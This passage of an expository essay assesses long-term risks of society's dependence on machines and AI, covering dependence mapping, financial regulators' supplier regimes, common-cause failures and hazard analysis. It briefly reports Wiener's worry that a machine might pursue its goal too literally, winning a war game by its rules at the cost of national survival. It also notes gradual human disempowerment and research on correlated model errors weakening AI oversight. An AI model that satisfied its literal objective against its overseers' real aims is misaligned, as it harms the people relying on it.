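# Assessing the long-term risks of dependence on advanced machines

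## What it means for a society to depend on machines

A society depends on a machine when, if the machine went away, people could not restore some function to an acceptable level within a tolerable time. Such dependence is old: the mathematician Norbert Wiener noted in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his mid-century book on the social effects of automation, that wheat farmers had long depended on the McCormick reaper and that large plantations were coming to depend on cotton-picking machines. Machines have since taken on a much wider range of work, including judging, diagnosing and deciding. Assessing the long-term risks means asking how such dependence could cause unintended harm over decades, how likely and severe that harm would be, and which older ways of doing the work are worth preserving.

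The subject draws on engineering psychology, risk analysis and the political theory of technology. Many of its basic ideas go back to work published between 1960 and 1983 by Wiener, the political theorist Langdon Winner, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge and the technology policy scholar David Collingridge.

### Dependence, use and trust

How much people use and trust a machine is a poor guide to whether they depend on it. A bookkeeper may use a pocket calculator all day and trust it completely, but if it breaks, she can use another or do the sums on paper. By contrast, telephone networks, power grids and financial exchanges synchronize their equipment using time signals from atomic clocks on navigation satellites. Few of the people who use these services know the signals exist, so they can hardly be said to trust them. If the signals failed, the services would continue only for as long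 as clocks on the ground stayed accurate without correction, unless engineers found another source of time first.

In a hypothetical health service, with invented figures, AI software reads 2,000 scans a day. Forty radiologists used to read them, at 50 a day each, but only ten remain, for the difficult cases. Without the software, those ten could read 500 scans a day. If 300 of the daily 2,000 are urgent, the radiologists could read all of those, so the service does not depend on the software for urgent scans. They could read only 200 of the other 1,700, and the backlog would grow by 1,500 a day. Whether this counts as dependence is determined by the time allowed. If patients with routine scans can safely wait ten days, and managers could hire enough readers from elsewhere before then, the service would have a fallback, meaning any other way of doing the machine's work (trained people, a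 second supplier, older equipment, paper procedures), and would not meet the definition of dependence. If the other hospitals in the region have dismissed their readers too, it would have no such fallback and would meet the definition. Nobody can check an assessor's claim that "the service depends on AI" unless the assessor specifies the function, the level and the time.

Lee and See's research review *Trust in Automation* (2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it, for instance because there is no time to engage it. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. It leads to what Parasuraman and Riley had called misuse, an over-reliance on automation that can result in monitoring failures or biased decisions. The opposite mistake is disuse. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who undermined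 the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

A person can over-rely on a machine without depending on it. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Lee and See describe this as a failure to intervene, which implies that the crew could have intervened. Conversely, the staff of the invented health service might trust the software only as much as its record warrants, check it where it is weak, and still be unable to do without it. Teaching them to be more sceptical would help with over-reliance but would not make them less dependent.

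Understanding a whole society's dependence also requires asking who depends on whom. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) objected to the comfortable idea that technical systems make everyone depend on one another. A household depends on its electricity company, but the company would scarcely notice losing that household. Winner thought that people who call this interdependence are confusing it with mere dependence. He wanted them to ask instead which components everything depends on, and which matter to relatively few others.

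Winner also proposed, expecting an outcry, that people disconnect a system to find out what depends on it. Groups would agree in advance to give up the car, the telephone or the television for a time, and would treat the needs and discomforts that surfaced as data. An institution might disconnect a crucial link and study the confusion that followed. He called the method epistemological Luddism and ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety. The method turns the definition of dependence into an experiment, but it cannot test the functions that matter most, because nobody can safely switch them off. A planned withdrawal is also gentler than a real loss, because everyone has prepared for it and can end it at will.

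### Four kinds of unintended harm

The most obvious harm is the sudden loss of the machine, for example through a power failure, a faulty update or a supplier's bankruptcy. Winner used the medical term apraxia, the inability to perform coordinated movements, to describe a technical system that stops or falls into chaos because one significant link has failed. He credited an early version of this idea to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who held that each advance in specialisation and standardisation reduces the disturbance that the industrial system as a whole can tolerate. Winner's own examples were the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast and the energy crisis that followed the 1973 Middle East war. He also noticed a political effect, which is that people who dread a breakdown come to see keeping every major system running as a moral duty and tampering by non-experts as malice. That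 attitude makes it harder to change the arrangement they have reason to fear.

A machine can keep running while making errors that nobody detects. People may fail to notice for two reasons. The first is speed, which Wiener (1960) discussed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He accepted that people could in principle understand any machine they build, but argued that they may not do so until the machine has finished its job, when their criticism no longer matters. Having an off switch is not enough, because the person operating it also needs to know when to use it. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The most advanced machines he could point to were draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20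 hours of play and training. But his argument rests on the difference in pace between people and machines, so it does not weaken as machines get faster.

The other reason is that attention lapses. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the control rooms of process plants, draws on studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Checking the computer's decisions is difficult in principle, because the owners installed it on the grounds that it decides better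 and faster than the operator. The operator can really judge only whether the results look acceptable. In the scan service, if a fault made the software miss one rare tumour, its reports would still look acceptable. Lee and See describe a further problem they call poor resolution, in which large changes in what a system can do may produce only small changes in how much people trust it. A new version of the software could be worse at one kind of scan without any change in the staff's confidence.

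Deskilling is the loss of a human ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when he takes over. He is also likely to take over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge declines too, because people retrieve well only what they use often, and they build up knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may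 need the greatest investment in training.

She recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators, though she cautioned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She argues from scattered studies and plant experience, and says that unused skills decay but does not measure the decay. How fast particular skills fade is an empirical question. Her argument has held up well enough that Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined three domains for places where the ironies persist.

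Loss of human influence is the hardest of the four to define. Wiener compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote. He suspected that many clever Greek slaves ended up directing their Roman owners. He also feared that machines would pursue their purposes too literally, as in the story of the monkey's paw, where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine trained on war games might likewise win by the rules it was given at the cost of national survival, if those rules did not match what the country wanted. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they need to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want.

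Winner used "autonomous technology" as a label for all claims that technology has somehow escaped human control. He did not endorse all of these claims, and he called the notion "patently bizarre", at least on its surface. He discussed two critics. George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will of their own. Seymour Melman, writing about weapons, held that men may be captives "but only of other men", and that talk of captivity to machines distracts from the people who make the decisions. Winner granted that such criticisms make sense and that his approach was one-sided. He kept to it because ordinary talk about politics tends to overlook how people adjust their aims and habits to what their systems require, which can happen without any machine having a will. A related present-day hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people could lose influence over the economy,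 culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover.

These harms worsen one another. A health service that loses its skilled readers loses the people who would keep it running during an outage and who are most likely to notice when the software is wrong.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity and what would have happened otherwise

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, such as a faulty update to medical scan software or the closure of the last training post for radiologists. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a list of hazards alone is not enough to estimate the risk.

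An estimate of likelihood needs to state the period it covers. If the chance of a month-long outage is 3 per cent in any one year (an invented figure), and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in thirty years is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. A hazard that looks negligible in an annual budget can therefore be more likely than not over a career.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, such as the number of deaths, late diagnoses or money lost, and how long it would last. A society can absorb many harms that it recovers from in a month, but it may never regain a skill that no living person can teach.

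Assessments of dependence involve two counterfactuals, or statements of what would have happened otherwise, that are easy to confuse. One compares the present with a world in which somebody removes the machine tomorrow, which shows whether society depends on it. To judge whether adoption was a good idea, we need to compare the present with a world that never adopted the machine, in which forty radiologists read the scans, miss some tumours too and sometimes fall ill. A society can depend heavily on a machine and still be better off for having adopted it.

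Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on which model to use, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. It probably applies to how two generations of machine diagnosis would affect the medical profession's ability to govern itself, but rarely to a day's outage, because engineers have records of outages.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Over decades the timing of a decision matters as much as its content, and on timing the classic text is Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge began from two conditions. To avoid the harmful effects of a technology, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. He thought that the two seldom hold together. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, noticed that Collingridge always spoke of a dilemma and never wrote it out as one, and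 did it for him. In substance the argument runs:

1. People try to control a technology either early, by predicting its consequences, or late, by reacting to them.
2. If they try early, they fail, because their predictions are unreliable.
3. If they try late, they fail, because the technology has become rigid.
4. So they fail either way.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have altered it, but nobody could have foreseen what it would do to the air or to social life. By the time everyone could see the effects, altering it had become slow and expensive. The cause is entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to change because other things have been built around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review restatement of the dilemma, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed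 it in social and economic life, and that this embedding also makes it hard to change.

Demand can adapt as well. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, to be safe, and build supply to match. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast seems to have been right. Something similar could happen in the scan service. If cheap readings led doctors to order twice as many scans, rehiring all forty radiologists would no longer be enough to read them all.

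Collingridge had little hope for better prediction. He held that people who decide about a new technology don't even have a full list of the possible outcomes, so they cannot calculate expected gains. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. This favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs where the cost of a later remedy is unknown. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He acknowledged that flexible arrangements are generally expensive and sacrifice economies of scale. Their benefit is close to what economists call option value, the gain from avoiding an irreversible step until more is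 known.

Croy's main objection concerns the cost of correctability. Nobody can spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, so somebody has to decide how much correctability is worth having. Let *c* be its extra cost, *p* the chance of a serious mistake, and *S* the loss that an easy correction would save. Correctability is worth the cost if *p* × *S* is greater than *c*, but estimating *p* and *S* requires the kind of prediction that Collingridge declared impossible. Future mistakes may be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be at least as reasonable. Croy also argues that if we were completely ignorant of what would happen, we would have no reason to prefer the correctable path to one picked at random.

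Collingridge had a partial reply, which Croy quotes, that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without forecasting the environment it will meet. That seems right. A manager can tell without a forecast that a contract with two suppliers is easier to undo than a contract with one. But this lets us rank options by flexibility without telling us how much to spend on it, and Croy is right that choosing requires both. His own answer is that our knowledge of most technologies' consequences lies somewhere between complete ignorance and hindsight. The consequences of the electric car, for example, were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. He would include some correctable options among those under development and adjust their share as predictions improve.

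This position is workable for dependence, because managers can often decide without a full forecast. Suppose a standby contract with a second supplier would cost the scan service £2 million a year and would save £100 million in a month-long outage (both figures invented). The contract is worth buying if the yearly chance of such an outage is above 2 per cent, so the managers need to know only whether the chance is above or below that figure. Where experts cannot agree even on that, Croy's objection still applies in full.

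### The case for dependence

An opposing view is that dependence is a normal consequence of specialisation. Most economists would find this obvious, but much writing about runaway machines leaves it out. People who spend their working lives on one task do it better than people who do a little of everything, but they need others for the rest. Machines extend this trade-off. Adam Smith, in a passage that Winner reproduces, traced the invention of labour-saving machines to the division of labour itself. On this view, the farmer who could no longer harvest without the reaper had swapped his skill with the scythe for a larger harvest rather than fallen into a trap, and few of his descendants would swap back. Much the same holds for piped water and electric light.

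If removing a machine would cause a large loss, that is partly because the machine does a lot of good, and any useful machine would be missed. Fallbacks also use money and working hours that could do good elsewhere. For example, a radiologist who spends one day a week on readings that software does equally well has less time for patients. Relying on a machine only partway can also make performance worse. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which this happened with computer aid, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

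This seems sound as a default, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever raises the alarm, but it has weak points. The judgement that most past dependence has been worthwhile rests on familiar cases, which are mainly ones that turned out well. Many older transitions were slow, and the old skills and tools remained for a generation as an unplanned fallback. The benefits of specialisation also come from exchange, in which each side needs the other, whereas Winner's household needs its electricity company much more than the company needs the household. Even if dependence is beneficial on average, it can still carry a small chance of a very large loss.

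An assessment therefore has to establish more than dependence. For the scan service, the assessor would start with the shortage of readers, then name a hazard and trace how it could harm patients, such as a faulty update from one supplier that leaves scans unread for three weeks. The assessor would also have to estimate the likelihood of that harm over a stated number of years, or admit that no estimate is possible. The estimate of severity has to subtract the harm that forty human readers would have caused through their own mistakes and absences. It also matters whether the dependence is getting harder to reverse, for example because training posts are closing, and whether a fallback exists that would cost less than the harm it prevents. Two services equally short of radiologists can differ widely on all these points. A failed update would do far less harm at a service with a second supplier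 that can take over in two days than at one without. But if both suppliers trained their software on the same scans, both programs may miss the same tumours.

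## Mapping what depends on what

To find out whether two suppliers would fail together, an assessor has to write down what each of them needs. The assessor has to do the same to test a hospital's belief that it could rehire its readers, since other hospitals may be counting on the same people. The result is a dependence map. Drawing one takes more patience than mathematics, but the order of the steps affects what ends up on it.

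### The procedure

The assessor starts with a function, something people need done, and considers the machines afterwards. For the scan service, the function might be getting a reliable reading of each scan to the doctor who ordered it. An assessor who started with the scan software would list its supplier and users, but could easily forget the archive that holds the images or the network that carries the report to the ward. Functions also outlast machines. The service may replace its software five times in thirty years, and patients will need their scans read throughout.

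Next, the assessor sets the minimum acceptable service and the longest tolerable interruption. Suppose managers decide that urgent scans must be read the same day and that routine ones can wait ten days (all figures for this service are invented). The assessor also chooses a horizon, the number of years to cover, because a fallback can disappear while the software stays the same. Today's ten radiologists can keep up with the urgent scans. If six retire over the next twelve years without being replaced, the other four could read only 200 of the 300 urgent scans a day, and the service would then depend on the software for urgent scans too.

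Then comes the list of what the function needs, layer by layer. For most AI services the layers are the model, the cloud (rented data centres on which the model runs), power, data and staff. For each item the assessor records what could replace it, how long the switch would take, and who controls access to it. Part of the map for the scan service might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Layer | What the function needs | Substitute | Switching time | Who controls access |
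|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier A's scan software | Supplier B's software, on standby | 2 days | Supplier A |
| Cloud | One company's data centres | Servers at the hospital | 3 months | The cloud company |
| Power | Mains electricity | Diesel generators with fuel for 48 hours | 15 seconds | The grid operator |
| Data | Image archive | Copies on the scanners' own disks | 4 hours | The archive's vendor |
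| Staff | Ten radiologists | Readers from an agency | 8 days | The health service |

If supplier A fails, supplier B can take over in two days, which is soon enough for routine patients, who can wait ten. Urgent scans can't wait two days, so radiologists handle those.

Substitutes also depend on other things, and the assessor has to list those as well. If supplier B rents its servers from the same cloud company as supplier A, switching to B's software won't help when the cloud fails, and the service would have to wait three months for its own servers. Radiologists need electricity, a screen and the image archive. Ten neighbouring hospitals may already have the agency's readers on their maps, each assuming it will get them. The assessor can stop following a branch on reaching an item whose loss could not push the service below its minimum. Switching times are guesses unless someone has rehearsed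 the switch.

The column on access is there because an item can work perfectly and still be unavailable. A supplier may end a contract or raise its price beyond what a hospital can pay, and a government may forbid an export. Engineers tend to leave such events off their lists because nothing has broken.

### Adoption figures

Officials and journalists often describe reliance on AI by the share of firms that use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that this share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in the United States in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. A florist who writes adverts with a chatbot counts as much in this figure as a lender that cannot approve a loan without a model. A firm may also truthfully say it does not use AI even though the company that runs its payroll could not work without it. Such a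 survey would also largely miss dependence on the satellite time signals that telephone networks and power grids use.

Adoption can even be higher where dependence is lower. Suppose 60 of 100 hospitals in one region use software to read scans, and all 60 have kept their human scan readers. In another region, 20 of 100 hospitals use it, and none of those 20 has kept its readers. The first region has three times the adoption but doesn't depend on the software for reading scans.

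Some surveys come closer to mapping dependence. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey of UK financial firms found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality AI systems, meaning the ones that matter most to the firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure is more useful because it singles out important systems and outside suppliers. But it doesn't show whether those systems rely on many suppliers or mostly on one, or how easily a firm could replace its supplier, both of which a map would include.

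### Sweden's vulnerability committee

Sweden once tried to make such an assessment for the whole country. In May 1977 its defence minister appointed a committee of seven to investigate how vulnerable computers had made Swedish society and what to do about it. The committee, known by its Swedish abbreviation SÅRK, published its conclusions in December 1979 as *ADB och samhällets sårbarhet* ("Automatic data processing and the vulnerability of society"). Its members knew of no equally broad official inquiry in any other country.

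They defined vulnerability as a society's lack of ability to withstand violence, damage and pressure. A sector counted as highly vulnerable if disrupting it would have serious consequences for society and an attacker could manage it at reasonable cost. This is a defence ministry's definition, and it fits accidents badly, but the committee's list of factors was wider. Four of them came from outside the computer systems: crime (including terrorism), misuse for political ends, war, and disasters and accidents. Another eleven lay within the way people used computers:

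- registers with sensitive contents
- systems that performed sensitive functions
- concentration
- integration between systems
- the scope for processing large masses of data
- poorly trained users
- poor hardware and software
- reliance on key staff
- missing documentation
- weak emergency planning
- dependence on other countries

The minister estimated in the instructions that about 80 per cent of all data processing took place in the big cities, a concentration that mattered most in a war. Work was also concentrated in large central systems and in service bureaus, companies that ran other firms' computing. One bureau might store and process information for tens of thousands of businesses. The committee recognised that a large centre could afford better protection than a small one, but argued that much of this protection was necessary because of the concentration.

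SÅRK observed that a system of no importance in itself could become important because another system needed it. It judged that Sweden's own engineers and stocks of spare parts could keep the computers running at their current scale for only a short time if war or a blockade cut off supplies. Even printer ribbons came from abroad. SÅRK also cited a 1975 warning by the Australian government that a foreign service bureau in a dispute with a public agency might refuse to serve the agency or withhold its data. And it noticed that many civilian computer staff were conscripts with command or specialist posts, so in a war their employers and the armed forces would need the same people.

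To collect this material, the committee interviewed large computer users in the spring of 1978, including public agencies, banks, insurers and manufacturers, and asked equipment suppliers about foreign dependence. Consultants wrote about the technology. The committee issued an interim report in June 1978. Dozens of agencies, companies and unions commented on it, and a large majority accepted its general conclusions. Interviews are a quick way to learn how systems fit together, but users are not neutral judges of their own weaknesses. Most of those interviewed did not think poor training made them noticeably vulnerable, but the committee still recommended more training.

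It concluded that vulnerability was unacceptably high and would keep rising without countermeasures. It saw hardly any way back to manual systems. Unless people planned a return carefully, they would probably have to start from scratch after a period of chaos, and winding down the big central systems would take at least as long as building them had. The members blamed this partly on how the decisions had been made, with agencies and companies computerising one by one and nobody assessing the combined effect.

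The committee drafted a vulnerability law to change that. Public bodies other than the armed forces would need a permit for their computer systems, unless a system plainly posed no risk. An official would review ten points: the contents of the registers, the structure of the system, its security, its reliance on staff, backup routines (by machine and by hand), crisis plans, documentation, dependence on outside systems, location, and any processing abroad. Private companies would need a permit only for population registers and for registers of people who might interest a foreign intelligence service. Banks, transport firms and other important companies would have to notify the authority, which would advise them. Existing systems would have five years to comply. The committee expected permit refusals only in exceptional cases.

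The review is much like the map above and has a familiar weakness. The committee thought that officials could estimate probabilities for some of the ten points but could judge most of them, and the total, only in words. That makes it hard to check later whether vulnerability has risen or fallen. SÅRK also warned readers that a long list of risks leaves too gloomy an impression, since many of the dangers were quite unlikely.

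Four years later *Resiliency of the computerized society* (1983), an American paper that cites a translation of the Swedish report, concluded that modern societies, or at least the United States, still appeared resilient. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a country can be exposed to serious damage and still recover from it. The Swedes asked whether a disruption could do serious damage, and the Americans asked whether society could absorb one without grave and lasting consequences.

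### How financial regulators map shared suppliers

In *Building operational resilience* (2021), the FCA required UK financial firms to identify their important business services and decide in advance the maximum tolerable disruption to each. This limit, called an impact tolerance, is measured in time and, where useful, in other quantities such as the number of customers affected. For example, a bank might decide that its customers could go without card payments for six hours before they came to serious harm. Firms had until March 2025 to ensure they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

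A bank that sets a tolerance assumes the failure will happen, so it does not need to know how likely the failure is. The idea is therefore easy to apply to hospitals or courts, where probabilities are hard to estimate. But it suits outages better than slow change. A bank could stay within every tolerance for twenty years while all its staff who could assess a loan by hand retired.

Firms can set tolerances alone, but no bank can tell from its own contracts how many other banks use the same supplier. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, supervisors pool this information. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). The three EU supervisors, for banking, insurance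 and securities, collect the registers and assess how important each supplier is to the system, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. A supplier that they provisionally judge critical may object before they make a final decision.

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology providers to the financial sector on 18 November 2025. It has 19 companies, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and IBM among them. The supervisors can now examine how these companies manage risk.

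A register of contracts leaves out anything firms use without a contract, such as satellite time signals. DORA also covers only technology. Mondaq's *Third-party Risk Management* reports that in 2026 the European Banking Authority issued separate guidelines for other outside services, requiring firms to map all their third-party dependencies. Someone still has to combine that map with the DORA register.

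Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents under DORA in 2025, of which about 29 per cent began with a failure at an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds caused little or no disruption. Some of these reports share a cause. An outage of TARGET Services, the euro area's payment and settlement systems, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal each led many firms to report. An analyst who treated the reports as independent would underestimate the chance that many firms fail on the same day.

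The UK has its own regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, and three regulators then jointly oversee those services. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the first designations did not come into force until 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. They covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November 2026, Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported the designation of BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which brought the total to nine.

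Designation lets regulators demand information from a supplier, assess its resilience and enforce rules on it. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators oversee only the services on which the whole financial sector relies, and banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers. Regulation may make a cloud company less likely to fail, but a bank still needs three months to switch unless it has paid for a substitute. Form3, which processes payments, runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, as its chief legal officer says in The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. The banks that use Form3 are better protected against the loss of a cloud, but they now all depend on Form3.

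Both regimes have been slower to deal with AI. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. After the July designations, the committee added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models. Google and Microsoft supply models through their clouds, but whether the regulators oversee these models depends on which services they count as systemic. In July 2026 the EU supervisors issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of the most advanced models, but according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, it places no new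 legal duties on the companies that build them.

Because several suppliers are critical in both jurisdictions, the EU and UK authorities agreed in January 2026 to share information about them and coordinate inspections, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*.

### When the fallback fails too

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail at once for the same reason. An example shows why regulators look so hard for shared suppliers. Suppose the scan service now runs the software of suppliers A and B side by side, and either could do all the work. Each is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, which would leave the service without a machine reader for about 0.9 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

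Now suppose that a tenth of each reader's downtime has a cause that stops both, such as a fault at the same cloud company. The calculation has two parts:

- Shared causes stop both readers for 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year.
- Separate causes happen to coincide for 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time, or about 0.7 hours a year.

The total is about 9.5 hours, more than ten times the first answer. In general, if each reader is down for a fraction *q* of the time and a share *β* of that downtime is common to both, then both are down for about *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)² of the time. Engineers call *β* the beta factor. Shared downtime makes up most of this once *β* exceeds about *q*, which is 1 per cent for these readers. Adding a third reader with the same shared cause would hardly help, because the 8.8 hours of shared downtime would remain.

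A yearly average can also mislead, because 8.8 hours a year might mean a few hours every year or a single outage of more than three and a half days once a decade. Managers who have promised same-day readings of urgent scans could cope with the short outages, but they would need the radiologists during the long one. The value of one tenth for *β* is also an assumption, since shared failures are rare and few organisations have recorded enough of them to estimate it. A map helps by identifying possible shared causes, which are worth removing even when nobody can quantify the risk.

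Some shared causes of failure are easy to leave off the map. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers that ran its Falcon software, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices went down, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, yet airlines, banks and hospitals on several continents had to stop work. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

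An assessor who lists only what a function needs would leave out Falcon, because nobody needs security software to read a scan or check in a passenger. The list should also include anything that can stop or alter the machines, such as automatic updates and remote administration. Market share is a poor guide to how much disruption a product can cause, since Falcon was on fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines and its failure grounded flights around the world.

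A decision can also be a common cause of failure. In 2026, a suspension of access affected both Fable and Mythos, two models from the AI company Anthropic. A customer who had listed one as the substitute for the other would have needed a third option, and spare servers would not have helped. Both models would have had the same entry in the column on who controls access.

Two programs can also both keep running and make the same mistake. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Language models have more in common than those programs did, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

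Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If mistakes were random, two wrong answers to a four-option question would match about 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable.

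These results come from test questions, and scan software may behave differently. The 60 per cent figure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, and doesn't measure how often that happens. Still, the results are good reason to doubt that a second company's software gives an independent opinion. Suppose suppliers A and B each miss 50 of every 1,000 tumours (again invented). If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same two or three. If B misses 40 per cent of the tumours that A misses, they both miss the same 20. The suppliers' separate accuracy figures would be the same in either case, so a hospital that wants B as a check on A has to run both on the same scans, with known results, and count the tumours that neither finds.

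## Finding the ways dependence could cause harm

Even a complete dependence map may not show how people could be harmed. The map of the scan service has one line for supplier A's software, but an outage, a bad update and the gradual loss of human readers would harm patients in different ways. To find such hazards, assessors can consult existing lists, examine a system part by part, study how people and machines control one another, or write stories about the future.

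### Checklists and taxonomies

A checklist is the quickest place to start. In an afternoon, a hospital manager could go through the eleven factors that Sweden's vulnerability committee published in 1979 and discover, say, that nobody has documented the image archive. A taxonomy sorts hazards into categories, so an assessor who sees that a category is empty has a reason to think again. Both work best for hazards that people already know about.

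The best-known taxonomy of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT first published in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks. They sorted each risk by cause (whether a person or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the AI's release) and by subject, in seven domains. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the repository later grew to more than 1,600 risks, and that many of them don't fit cleanly into a single category.

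The human-computer interaction domain has two parts. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people who trust or rely on AI too much, including those who become emotionally attached to it. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand over important decisions to a machine, or lose them to one, and who may feel powerless or think less well as a result. Neither part covers dependence without overreliance, so an assessor using the repository would have to add it.

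In the 2024 edition, 41 per cent of the source documents mentioned any risk from human-computer interaction, the lowest share of the seven domains. The highest was 76 per cent, for the failures and limitations of AI systems. These figures measure what researchers write about, and researchers may neglect a hazard because it is minor or because it develops slowly.

Grey and Segerie instead classify enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for mental work they used to do themselves, as one of the systemic risks that build up over time, along with mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The category can affect which remedy people think of. Someone who treats the loss of scan readers as a problem of human-computer interaction will probably think of retraining the staff, but is more likely to count the training posts left in the region if they see it as a systemic risk.

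### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military took up in the late 1940s, engineers go through a system part by part and list how each part could fail, what might cause each failure, and what its effects would be. In a common version, they also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. In an invented example, a standby generator that fails to start might get 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, and a printer that jams every day might get 2 × 9 × 3 = 54, though the generator failure is clearly more important. The product is a rough guide to where to look first, and sensible engineers examine any failure with a high severity score, whatever its total.

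FMEA suits equipment with separate parts and familiar faults, such as generators and network switches. It is much weaker where every part works and the harm comes from how the parts interact. A presentation from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, points out that a system can be unsafe without being unreliable, and vice versa. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in December 1999 because working parts interacted badly. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the sequence. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered this as a touchdown, and the computer shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors had detected a real vibration and the software had followed its instructions, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts could have missed the hazard.

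### STPA, step by step

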